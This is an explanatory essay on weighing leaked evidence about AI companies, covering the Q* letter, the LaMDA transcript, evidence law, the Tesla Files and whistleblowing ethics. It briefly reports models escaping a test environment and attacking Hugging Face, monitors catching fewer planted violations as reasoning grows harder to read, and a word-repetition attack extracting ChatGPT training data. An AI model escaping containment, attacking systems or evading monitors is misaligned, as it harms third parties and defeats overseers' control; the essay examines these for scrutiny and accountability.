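In November 2023, just after Sam Altman's brief removal as OpenAI's chief executive, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a letter to the board. Two unnamed people told Reuters that several researchers had written to warn of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The report also described a project called Q*, which one of the two said could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do.

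But a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*. The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cites two people familiar with the board's thinking who said the same and added that it was not clear anyone had written one.

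The story contains several claims, and the evidence for them differs:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q* | Reuters' sources and a separate report by The Information | OpenAI published no details |
| Q* could solve simple mathematics problems | One of Reuters' sources, and The Information's report of a breakthrough | No outsider had tested it |
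| Researchers wrote a warning letter | The two sources who spoke to Reuters | Nobody produced the letter |
| The letter helped cause Altman's removal | The same two sources | Sources in two other reports said the board never received it |
| Q* could threaten humanity | The researchers' opinion, as the two sources described it | The sources did not specify the danger |

The conflicting accounts could all be honest if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors. In late 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which were better at mathematics. This makes it more plausible that the sources described a real advance, but does not show that a letter existed or that the advance was dangerous.

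Readers at the time looked for confirmation of the leak in remarks that were weak evidence for it. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said an internal OpenAI message had acknowledged both the project and the letter, while a spokesperson said the message had only alerted staff to media stories. Altman later called the matter "an unfortunate leak", which BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* took as a partial acknowledgement, but he could have said the same about a leak that was partly wrong. The Decoder also suggested that an anonymous account might have meant Q* when it posted in September that "AGI has been achieved internally", though the claim was vague enough to fit almost any later news.

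### Blake Lemoine's LaMDA transcript

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued that the company's experimental chatbot LaMDA was *sentient*, meaning it had feelings and experiences. His main evidence was an interview he and a colleague conducted with it, which leaked to The Washington Post and which he also published. Google put him on paid leave, partly for leaking confidential information. The transcript was real, but it did not support his conclusion. Kahn (2022) reports in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that AI researchers overwhelmingly rejected it.

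The interview that readers saw was edited together from nine conversations on two days in March. In a note at the end of the internal version, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explained that he and his colleague had shortened the conversations, changed the order of some exchanges and reworded some of their own prompts, which they marked as edited, but had not altered the wording of LaMDA's replies. The introduction to his published version mentions the joined sessions and the edited prompts, but not the changed order.

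The prompts matter more than the editing in judging how far the LaMDA transcript can be trusted. Early in the conversation, Lemoine told the chatbot he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. According to Euronews (2022), he later wrote that LaMDA had been asked to make the best case it could for being considered sentient. A chatbot that produces plausible replies would make that case whether or not it felt anything.

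Lemoine did not know which version of the model he had been talking to, because the interface hid it. He also noted that LaMDA's personality could vary between conversations. He responsibly linked to the full transcripts so that colleagues with access could check his editing, but this did not help most readers of the newspaper. His access let him report what LaMDA had written, but it did not make him better able than anyone else to tell whether it had feelings.

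Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reports that Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, replied that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that the company knew of nobody else making such sweeping claims. This shows that Lemoine's conclusion was unusual, but not whether it was correct. A simple way to test the transcript's value as evidence would have been to ask LaMDA for the best case that it was not sentient and see whether the answer was just as fluent.

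### What a model's output can prove

The LaMDA transcript also shows why a model's statements about its own workings are poor evidence. According to one reply, LaMDA's code contained variables for tracking its emotions. Lemoine pointed out that LaMDA was largely a neural network with billions of weights, and that nobody knew how to find feelings in it. Another reply listed time with friends and family among LaMDA's pleasures, although LaMDA had no family.

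Chatbots can invent text when asked for their instructions. Getting the same text several times is a useful check, but a model can repeat an invention, especially on settings that favour its most probable output, so the Claude "soul document" needed Anthropic's confirmation.

A single transcript is also weak evidence of how often a model behaves in a certain way. If a fault appears in one of every 1,000 conversations, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and can then publish that conversation without mentioning the others. The engineer's report has the same weakness, because two escapes would be a rate of 10% in 20 test runs but 0.01% in 20,000.

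A transcript can show that a fault is possible, but a count of all the attempts is needed to show how common it is. If the company had claimed that its model could not leave the test environment, one well-documented escape would prove it wrong. A rare fault can still be serious. If 100 million people each had one conversation a day, a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 would affect about 100,000 people a day.

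Test results need similar care. To interpret one, a reader has to know:

- which version of the model the testers used and what they told it to do;
- which tools it had, and which safeguards were on;
- how many times they ran the test, and what they counted as a failure.

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test with some safeguards off, so it does not show how often the same models would attack anyone with those safeguards on. A test may also make a model look safer than it is if the testers give it too little time or too few tools.

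### When many sources count as one

A reader can estimate how far each new piece of evidence should change her mind. In a hypothetical case, she starts by thinking there is a one in five chance that a company left its tests unmonitored, which is odds of 1 to 4. When a document leaks, she judges that such a document would be six times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. Multiplying her odds by this *likelihood ratio* gives 6 to 4, or 1.5 to 1.

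A second source who saw the tests himself might be three times as likely to give his account if the claim were true as if it were false. If he is only repeating the rumour behind the document, he would tell much the same story either way, so the likelihood ratio might be 1.3.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the latest item | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
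| Leaked document | 6 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Document and an independent source | 3 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Document and a source repeating the rumour | 1.3 | 1.95 to 1 | 66% |

Independence matters more as the number of sources grows. Five independent sources with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise the probability above 99%, while five people repeating one rumour would leave it not far above 66%, because each repetition adds almost no evidence. Readers cannot tell whether the more than two dozen people who spoke to Axios about unreleased models were closer to independent sources or to people repeating one rumour.

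Separate denials can also come from the same person. The Verge's source on the Q* letter may have been one of the two people who spoke to The Messenger, or may have heard about the letter from them. Reporters can reduce this problem by asking each source how they know, and whether they can add a detail nobody else has mentioned.

Easy forgery affects an earlier step in the calculation, the document's ratio. If anyone can produce a convincing document in minutes, one will turn up more often when the claim is false. If the ratio fell from 6 to 2, the reader would put the claim's probability at 33% instead of 60%. The method doesn't settle which ratio is right, but she can use it to find the assumption that she and a sceptic disagree about.

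### When only the company has the rest

A leaked page often lacks context that only the company can supply. The company can call the page misleading without showing why, sometimes to protect a trade secret. It can also release only the context that helps it.

OpenAI's chief scientist called the September 2026 report on Astra's design "confused", according to Hindustan Times. Readers can't tell from that word alone which part was wrong. A denial is more useful if it names the mistake and gives a fact that someone else can check, because the company then risks embarrassment if it is lying. For example, "The escapes happened in a test with the network controls switched off, and METR has the logs" would be far more useful than "this lacks context". A refusal to comment is very weak evidence either way, since many companies have a policy of not discussing leaks.

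Companies also dispute true reports, and they can now do so by suggesting that the evidence was faked with AI. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. His family sued and wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements he had made on Autopilot's safety. Tesla's lawyers argued that Musk could not remember the details and that he was a frequent target of *deepfakes*, realistic fakes made with AI, but they had not shown that any of the recordings was fake. In April 2023 a California judge called the deepfake argument "deeply troubling" and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

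### Leaked documents in court

American federal courts set a low bar for authenticity. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (*Article IX. Authentication and Identification*, 2011), the party offering a document needs only enough evidence to "support a finding" that it is what they claim. The jury can still decide that it is fake. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) explains that the same rule covers emails, texts and social media posts.

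The engineer could satisfy the rule by testifying that she copied the report from her employer's system. If she wants to stay anonymous, the report's contents may be enough. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), the Iowa Supreme Court applied Iowa's version of the rule to a video of a sexual assault. Police had never found the device that recorded it, but the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had altered this video, and that the court held this was not enough to exclude it. By similar reasoning, a leaked report full of project names and details that only staff would know might be admissible without testimony from the person who leaked it.

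The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers who draft changes to the federal rules, has prepared a stricter test for deepfakes but has not adopted it. A party who alleges AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence of it. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee held the rule back in May 2026 because courts had seen few such disputes, and only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with one.

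That low number is reassuring only if judges and juries notice fakes. Three Florida State University scholars question whether they can, in a paper whose abstract is on Legal Theory Blog (*Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). OpenAI and Meta also warned in October 2026 that deepfakes could challenge the courts, according to International Business Times UK (*OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026).

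An authentic document can still be *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. An important exception usually lets a company's opponent in court use statements that the company's employees made about their work. A customer suing the developer could therefore probably use the engineer's report. A newspaper article describing the report would normally be hearsay, and so would an anonymous quotation in it.

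A proposed change to the hearsay rules could matter to employees who speak up and later retract what they said. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) expected it to take effect on 1 December 2026 if it received final approval. Suppose an engineer tells a colleague that nobody monitored a test, then testifies at trial that somebody did. The new rule would let the jury treat her earlier remark as evidence of what happened, and not only as a reason to doubt her testimony. The current rule generally allows this only if the earlier statement was made under oath.

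Hearsay rules do not fit a model's output well, because nobody can cross-examine a model. If a family sues over a chatbot's harmful advice, the words themselves matter, and the family does not need to show that they were true. For cases where someone instead offers an AI system's conclusion as fact, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a Rule 707, which would hold AI output to the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The committee has put off a decision on this rule too. Its draft guidance tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the result. These are also sensible questions to ask about a leaked AI transcript.

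A stolen document can still be admissible in court. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no government official had taken part in the theft. In a civil case, however, a judge can penalise a party for obtaining documents improperly.

A leak is often more useful to courts and regulators as a guide to which originals to demand than as evidence. A person suing a company must normally describe plausible wrongdoing before she can make it hand over its files, and a leaked document can supply the facts she needs. She can then request the original, earlier drafts and the underlying logs, and formally ask the company to admit or deny that the leaked copy is genuine. Regulators and legislators can make similar demands without first proving that the leak would be admissible at trial. After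 Meta's chatbot rules leaked, Senator Josh Hawley asked the company for earlier drafts and internal risk reports.

The company's original files can show whether a leaked copy was complete and whether the company later changed its practice. Readers of the leak may never learn either, because judges often order both sides in a lawsuit to keep a company's confidential files secret.

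## Harm to third parties and ways to limit it

A *third party* is anyone affected by a disclosure other than the discloser and the company. When a judge seals a company's files in a lawsuit, the seal also protects the customers and employees whose details are in them. People whose details are in a leaked file have to rely on the source and the publisher for that protection.

### Who bears the harm

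Users may tell a chatbot about an illness or an affair that they have kept from their families. If a published chat mentions a user's job and town, it can identify her even without her name. If a disclosure includes employees' addresses and social security numbers, thieves can try to borrow money in their names, and the employees cannot easily change either detail.

A source's colleagues may come under suspicion. If five people opened a file before it leaked, at least four of them are innocent, but the company may suspect them all and ask to search their phones, as OpenAI did in 2026. Staying anonymous protects the source but leaves her colleagues unable to clear their names.

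An unrepaired flaw can harm organisations that had no part in the dispute. If a leaked report explains how to break into an AI coding tool, attackers can use the method against any business that runs the tool, and most of those businesses cannot fix the flaw themselves.

The public is at risk if dangerous technical detail spreads. The record of a biological-risk test may include the model's answers. Someone who publishes those answers to prove that the model is unsafe gives the same dangerous information to every reader, including people who have never used the model. The developer cannot recall the published text, even if it later repairs the model.

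### Leaked designs and imitation

A leaked design can also undermine safety work at other companies. If a leak reveals that a method makes a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read, competitors can invest in that method with less risk of failure. Their safety staff then have to argue against copying something known to give a rival an advantage.

OpenAI's chief scientist raised this worry after the September 2026 report on Astra's design. Researchers value readable reasoning partly because nobody planned it. According to Hindustan Times, Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta, called it a "happy coincidence that we want to hang onto".

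There is no public evidence that the Astra report led anyone to copy the design. Staff at AI companies were discussing more opaque models that summer, before the report appeared. Jonas Geiping and colleagues had published a working model in February 2025 that used "recurrent depth", which repeats the same internal layers. Competitors may still have learned from the report that a leading developer thought such a technique worth using in its best model, which they could not learn from academic papers. Outsiders also learned from it that OpenAI's models might be getting harder to monitor, and a reporter can give that warning without explaining the technique.

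### The Tesla Files

The Tesla Files exposed safety complaints about a driver-assistance system along with a lot of personal data. Lukasz Krupski prepared cars for delivery at a Tesla service centre in Norway. AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski* describes how he burned himself pulling a burning component out of a car in a hall full of vehicles. Elon Musk thanked him by email and invited further feedback, so Krupski told him about missing fire extinguishers. His manager later said Krupski's emails to Musk had caused problems, and Tesla moved him to a less visible job.

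In late 2021 Krupski discovered that he could open almost any Tesla file, including customers' safety complaints. He reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that November. AIWI says Tesla dismissed him the following month. WeMoral's *Whistleblower reveals 100 Gigabytes of Tesla Files* dates the dismissal to 2022 and says the SEC closed his complaint without a full review.

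The German newspaper Handelsblatt heard from a first insider in November 2022. It eventually received more than 100 gigabytes of data in 23,398 files. (AIWI's figure of 2,300 documents is probably a slip.) Bender, Dörner and colleagues (2023), in *Zu gefährlich für die Straße*, counted these reports from customers:

| What customers reported | Number in the files |
|---|---|
| Cars accelerating by themselves | More than 2,400 |
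| Braking problems | More than 1,500, including 139 unwanted emergency stops and 383 "phantom" stops after false collision warnings |
| Crashes | More than 1,000 |
| Driver-assistance incidents that raised safety concerns | More than 3,000 |

Krupski's fundraising page, *Support Truth and Justice*, gives exact totals of 2,469 for acceleration and 3,019 for driver assistance, which fit the newspaper's figures.

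The complaints ran from 2015 to March 2022, during which time Tesla delivered about 2.6 million cars with its Autopilot software. If every acceleration complaint concerned a different car, fewer than one car in 1,000 drew such a complaint. This is not a failure rate, because Tesla labelled these entries as what a customer "claims", and some drivers may have pressed the wrong pedal, while others may have had the same problem and never complained. The categories may also overlap.

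Two other kinds of document revealed more about Tesla's own conduct. In a presentation from May 2018, an engineer apparently put unintended braking and acceleration in the most serious category of fault and noted that they endangered customers without warning. Staff instructions allowed employees to give customers technical findings only by word of mouth, not by email, text or voicemail.

Handelsblatt spent about six months checking the material. Its reporters met insiders for two days and watched them search Tesla's system without ever being denied access. The reporters then contacted dozens of customers and employees, all of whom confirmed the information about themselves. One former manager looked up his old salary and found the leaked figure correct "to the cent".

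The newspaper also hired the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, which found no sign that the data came from anywhere other than Tesla's systems or their surroundings. The institute could not rule out a professional forgery, because nobody had secured the files by forensic methods. WeMoral overstates this result by saying the institute confirmed the files were authentic. Tesla's response was stronger evidence that the data came from the company. Tesla answered none of the newspaper's 65 questions, but its lawyer accused a "disgruntled former employee" of taking the data and demanded a copy.

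### The people in Tesla's spreadsheets

According to Bender and colleagues, the leaked Tesla files included the salaries and home addresses of more than 100,000 current and former employees, and customers' bank details. The Verge's *Tesla points to ‘insider wrongdoing’ as cause of massive employee data leak* reported in August 2023 that Tesla later counted over 75,000 affected workers and blamed two former employees. The counts may differ because they cover different kinds of data or groups of staff.

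Handelsblatt did not publish the spreadsheets, and there are no known reports that anyone used them for fraud. The employees still had reason to be angry because they could not know who else held copies. The union IG Metall demanded that Tesla tell staff about every breach of their data, according to Auto-Medienportal's *„Handelsblatt“: Tesla-Files nähren Zweifel an Elon Musks Versprechen*. In the United States, employees sued Tesla over the exposure, but in January 2025 a judge sent the case to private arbitration.

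Tesla had created part of this risk itself. In September 2018 an employee in Las Vegas warned that groups with more than 25,000 members could open sensitive files. The leak gave outsiders access as well.

Some of the files had become harmless with age. In December 2021 an employee recorded that a failed alarm had left a Tesla site in Norway unguarded for days. The information would have helped burglars if the newspaper had published it that week, but it was useless to them by May 2023.

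### What regulators and courts did

The data protection commissioner in Brandenburg, where Tesla has its German factory, passed the case to the Dutch authority because Tesla's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. EU law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, or up to $3.26 billion for Tesla in 2022. WeMoral reports that no fine on that scale has followed.

There is only weak evidence for Krupski's claim that his disclosures prompted investigations of Tesla's cars in the United States. NHTSA had been investigating 830,000 Teslas since June 2022 and had secured a software recall of 362,000 cars in February 2023, three months before the story appeared. It announced a recall of about two million cars in December 2023 and opened another investigation in October 2024, after four crashes. The leak and the report Krupski sent NHTSA in 2021 may have added to the pressure, but the agency's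 actions and their timing do not show how much.

Tesla obtained an injunction against Krupski in a Norwegian court in May 2023, and police searched his home on 1 June and seized his devices. In July 2024 a district court lifted the injunction and found that he was a whistleblower, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Norwegian court recognises Lukasz Krupski as a whistleblower* (2024). In December the court held that Tesla had retaliated unlawfully. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Lukasz Krupski wins retaliation case against Tesla* reports that the court awarded him 150,000 kroner in damages and nearly two million in legal costs. The damages were roughly a twentieth of the €250,000 he had sought, according to Carscoops.

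At the end of 2025, an appeal court upheld Krupski's costs in the injunction case and ordered Tesla to delete the data gathered in the search. Krupski writes that Norway's Supreme Court refused Tesla's appeal on 27 March 2026. That refusal probably concerned the injunction and the seized data, since the appeal court had not yet heard the main compensation case. It had scheduled that hearing for 15 April 2026, and no ruling is publicly known. Krupski says he was unemployed and deeply in debt at the time.

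### Taking less, removing details and asking experts

The most reliable way for a source to protect people's data is not to copy it. Krupski's safety claim rested on the complaint tables and a few presentations. The two-day demonstration could have shown that ordinary staff could open the files, without copies of 100,000 salaries. But reporters used the personal details to find customers and check the staff records, so a smaller leak would have been harder to verify. A source who takes only the most damaging pages can also mislead people. If the engineer left out the test runs in which her company's model stayed contained, readers could not work out how often it escaped.

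*Redaction* means removing parts of a document before publishing it. Deleting the text is safer than covering it. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a document with blacked-out passages that anyone could read by copying and pasting them. A publisher can replace each name with a consistent label, such as "User 7", so that readers can see when one person made several complaints, but readers might then identify that person by combining the details. Readers also have to trust that the removed words would not have changed the meaning.

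A newspaper can describe a document without publishing it. Handelsblatt reported that a confidential presentation explained in 40 steps how to assemble Tesla's "Roadrunner" battery module. This showed readers that valuable secrets had apparently been poorly protected, but gave competitors almost no help in building the battery. However, readers cannot check whether the reporter understood the document or left out an important qualification.

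Reporters may need a specialist to tell them which details are dangerous. Handelsblatt showed a former chief engineer at a leading carmaker only one passage of a leaked report on Tesla's Cybertruck, which limited what he learned about Tesla's other secrets. He said that a structural problem like the one described should not exist a year before production. An expert reviewing a biological test, however, would have to see the dangerous answers, so one more person could leak them.

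Experts may also disagree or change their minds about whether information is too dangerous to publish. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended leaving the methods out of two papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. The following March it reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both, though its members were divided over one. The review delayed the research by months, and experts still did not agree on the danger.

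### Deadlines for repairing a flaw

In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the person who finds a flaw tells the owner privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Without a deadline, the owner could delay the repair indefinitely. The drawback of waiting is that users stay exposed without knowing it.

These were three widely used deadlines in 2025:

| Organisation | Usual deadline | Main exceptions |
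|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between researchers and companies | 45 days | Earlier or later in special cases, such as an attack already under way |
| Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws | 90 days, with another 30 before it publishes details if the owner repairs the flaw in time | 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw |
| Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers | 120 days | It may first publish a limited warning with advice on reducing the risk |

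Waiting periods before public disclosure suit software that a company can repair by changing code and sending out an update. A flaw in an AI model may have no faulty line of code to change, because the behaviour comes from training. The developer can block certain requests within days, but retraining the model may take months. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot repair the copies that other people already have.

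In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print text from its training data, including a stranger's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. OpenAI could block that request in that time, but other requests might still have extracted the memorised text.

Flaws in computer hardware are a closer comparison for AI than flaws in ordinary software. Google researchers told chip makers about Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor design flaws, in June 2017, and the public learned of them in January 2018. Companies used the roughly seven months in between to prepare software that reduced the risk, although they could not replace the chips already in use.

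For a flaw in a model, it would make sense for the deadline to apply to the first measure that substantially reduces the danger, such as a filter or a limit on access. The finder could announce the flaw and its severity after 45 or 90 days but withhold the method for exploiting it for longer. Project Zero began testing a similar approach in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the product and the deadline but gives no technical details.

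Withholding the method also has drawbacks. Other developers cannot test their models for the same weakness unless the finder tells them privately, and each person who receives the method could leak it. A long delay gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves, perhaps with an AI tool.

### One file with three kinds of danger

A hypothetical file from a large developer contains 40 user chats, the record of a failed biological-risk test and several pages on the model's design. In the test, the model gave useful help with a dangerous pathogen in 15% of 200 attempts. The company's limit for release was 1%, but a manager approved the release anyway. According to the design pages, monitors caught 90 of 100 planted violations by the previous model but only 60 of 100 by this one.

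| Part of the file | Publish | Summarise | Withhold | What readers can no longer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chats | The number of chats and the months they cover | The kinds of request and how the model responded | Names, account details and full conversations | Whether users pushed the model into its answers |
| Biological-risk test | The model version, the limit, the result and the manager's approval | How the testers judged an answer useful | The pathogen, the prompts and the answers | Whether the answers were really dangerous, and whether someone else gets the same result |
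| Model design | The fall in violations caught, from 90 to 60 | That a design change made reasoning harder to read | The technique, the code and any gain in capability | Whether the design caused the fall, and why the company accepted it |

The newspaper could recover some of this lost value. It could print a chat in full if the user agreed, though reporters would have to use her private details to contact her. Two biosecurity experts with no ties to the company could read the test answers and say whether they went beyond what is in a textbook. Readers would have to trust the experts without seeing the answers, but could judge the experts' qualifications.

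Competitors would have a strong reason to look for the design if they knew it had greatly improved the model. This is a reason to withhold the gain in capability, even though it reveals no technique. But leaving it out weakens the story, because readers then do not see what the company got in exchange for poorer monitoring.

After all these cuts, the disclosure would still include the test score and the manager's approval. They are specific enough for the company to confirm or deny, and they don't help a bioterrorist or a competitor. A regulator could receive the rest in confidence.

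### Whether leaks reduce outside scrutiny

Some people argue that leaks lead companies to share less with external evaluators, who then find fewer dangers. Anthropic gave a high risk of leaks as its reason for limiting what staff could tell METR about model architecture, according to Hindustan Times. This is direct evidence that fear of leaks reduced sharing, but it does not tie the limits to a particular leak or show that evaluators found fewer dangers as a result.

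The evidence does not show that leaks have reduced evaluators' access overall. Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research were both announced after the report on Astra. OpenAI was already reluctant to show evaluators its intellectual property before the report, so the leak cannot have caused that reluctance.

The fired researchers feared that OpenAI would shut out evaluators, but the pilot has not borne this out. Korbak's second-hand report of frightened colleagues suggests a different effect. Staff could stop volunteering the informal explanations that help evaluators know what to ask for, even while the company expands its formal agreements with evaluators. The dismissals may have contributed more to the colleagues' fear than the leak did.

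Comparing the access a company gave evaluators before and after a leak, including what they asked to see and what it refused, would better show whether leaks lead companies to restrict access. METR has proposed that developers disclose limits on access, which would make this comparison possible. Companies also have other reasons to refuse, such as avoiding embarrassment, and citing leaks does not show that a refusal was necessary. If an evaluator could inspect a design on the company's own computers without taking a copy, the risk of a leak would be a weaker reason to withhold it.

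## When going public is justified

An engineer who has taken the dangerous details out of a test report still has to decide whether to publish the rest. She can't infer the answer from what her employer may lawfully do to her, because a disclosure can be right without statutory protection or wrong without giving anyone grounds to sue.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns, and to support open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected. The fourth principle went furthest,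 and would commit companies not to retaliate against staff who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed".

The signatories say employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Once a company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, they say employees should try it before going public. Until such a process exists, employees should remain free to go straight to the public.

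By these criteria, most employees would probably still be justified in going straight to the public in late 2026. California's SB 53 requires large developers to pass anonymous reports to their directors, but not to an independent organisation. Anthropic's staff can talk to METR, but that channel is not known to be anonymous.

One signatory, William Saunders, illustrated the principle with a good and a bad example of going public in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In the good example, company policy allows 30 days for a reply to an anonymous report. An employee called Eve waits 30 days, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. In the bad example, she ignores the process and posts a rant that reveals intellectual property.

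The case is harder if the company replies on day 29 with reasons Eve finds unconvincing. Saunders wants companies to tolerate employees who say publicly that the process has failed, but he doesn't explain who decides whether it has. If Eve alone decides, the condition restrains only people who were already careful. A fairer test would be whether the reply addressed the danger.

In response to the letter, OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. No large developer is publicly known to have accepted the fourth principle. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected on X that the principle would let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgement, and that product teams would then keep them out of sensitive discussions. That exclusion would be a real drawback, because safety staff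 can't catch problems in plans they never see. But refusing to accept the principle may also make employees afraid to raise concerns at all, as Tomek Korbak said his former colleagues at OpenAI had become.

### Permission and duty

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test in a 1981 article on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes it in De George's own words. An engineer may go public about a product's safety if:

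1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm;
2. she has told her superiors;
3. after getting no satisfaction from them, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

Someone who is justified in going public has a *duty* to do so only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. A later wording of these conditions, on a TU Delft course page, counts harm to bystanders and the general public as well as to users. This wording suits AI systems because they can attack organisations that never bought them.

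De George's conditions require the engineer to go to the board before going public, but not to a regulator. Someone who has been to the board may therefore go to a newspaper without contacting the state attorney general, and contacting the attorney general does not replace going to the board. The duty to go public that he describes would arise very rarely in AI, because an insider can seldom know in advance that a news story will prevent the harm.

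In 1996 the philosopher Michael Davis argued that this approach fits real whistleblowers badly. The theory treats disclosure as something people owe others when the harm to themselves is modest, but whistleblowers usually suffer heavily. Many expose fraud or deception that injures nobody physically. Many fail, or speak too late to prevent anything. For example, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, testified about the launch after the shuttle exploded.

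Davis based the duty on complicity instead. Whistleblowers, he wrote, are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal" (quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*). He argued that an employee must speak if her organisation is doing serious moral wrong and her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Her belief has to be justified and true, but she needn't show that speaking will succeed. Davis didn't separately require her to exhaust reporting channels, although if talking to her manager would end the wrong, her work would no longer contribute to it. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the theory and cases such as Challenger.

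Under Davis's theory, the engineer who runs the unmonitored tests has a duty to speak, but a payroll clerk who happens to see the report probably doesn't. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) starts from the broader idea that people who know of wrongdoing in their organisation, possibly including the clerk, can become complicit by saying nothing.

### From state secrets to company secrets

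More recent philosophers have concentrated on people who leak government secrets. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls this "political vigilantism", because the leaker challenges how a democratic state uses power by crossing a boundary the state has drawn. She thinks a leak can still be permissible if it exposes serious wrongdoing or policies the public ought to debate, if the leaker has generally tried lawful routes first, and if they take serious precautions against harm. The leaker can skip a lawful route they have reason to think would be useless. Delmas treats these conditions as constraints that normally apply rather than as a strict checklist.

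The political philosopher Eric Boot agrees that such leaks need justifying. He calls them *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a real moral reason against them that stronger reasons can outweigh. They break a promise, violate the duties of a job and disregard a democratic decision about who may know what. His conditions are stricter than Delmas's, since he requires grave government wrongdoing and expects leakers to exhaust other channels. Eslami (2023) answers in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing* that one could just as easily call whistleblowing pro tanto right, and that both labels are mistaken.

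| Philosopher | What the test establishes | What the disclosure must reveal | Whether other channels come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| De George | Permission, or a duty if two more conditions hold | Serious harm from a product | Yes, up to the board |
| Davis | Duty | Serious moral wrong that the person's own work supports | No separate requirement |
| Delmas | Permission | Serious government wrongdoing, or policies the public ought to debate | Usually, unless they would be useless |
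| Boot | Permission | Grave government wrongdoing | Yes |

The argument that leaks override democratic decisions is much weaker for company secrets than for state secrets, because voters elect governments but did not elect OpenAI's managers to decide what the public may know about AI. Leaking a model design, unlike leaking an embarrassing email, still goes against a democratic decision, because legislatures passed the laws that protect trade secrets.

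Signing a confidentiality agreement also creates some moral obligation to keep it. Delmas argues that the strength of this obligation depends partly on what the person promised, since nobody has to keep a promise to conceal a murder. By this reasoning, an engineer has a strong obligation to keep model designs secret, but a much weaker one to conceal evidence that her company is endangering people.

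A duty to go public is harder to defend than a permission to do so, because the person who speaks may lose a great deal. Boot (2022) points out in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that whistleblowers have faced demotion, bullying, dismissal and even prison, which is a reason to regard their actions as going beyond duty. A duty to use a safe formal channel is easier to accept. The engineer could reasonably be blamed for never telling anyone about the unmonitored tests, but not for refusing to give up her career over them.

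### The exit agreements and the model design

The leak of OpenAI's exit agreements, which threatened departing employees' equity if they would not promise silence, is fairly easy to justify. The leaked papers exposed no user's data and no dangerous technique. Secrecy was part of the harm, so publication immediately undid some of it. OpenAI resisted when departing employees asked for more time, which is some evidence that private complaints would have failed, though it isn't public whether the leakers had gone to the board.

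De George's rule does not clearly permit even this leak. A severance contract is not a product, and it injures people only indirectly, if it silences researchers who would have warned them of a danger. The case supports Davis's complaint that harm is too narrow a test. Under Davis's own theory, the duty to disclose would fall mainly on the lawyers and managers who enforced the terms. Delmas's conditions fit the case better once applied to a company, because the public had good reason to want to know and the leak put almost nobody else at risk.

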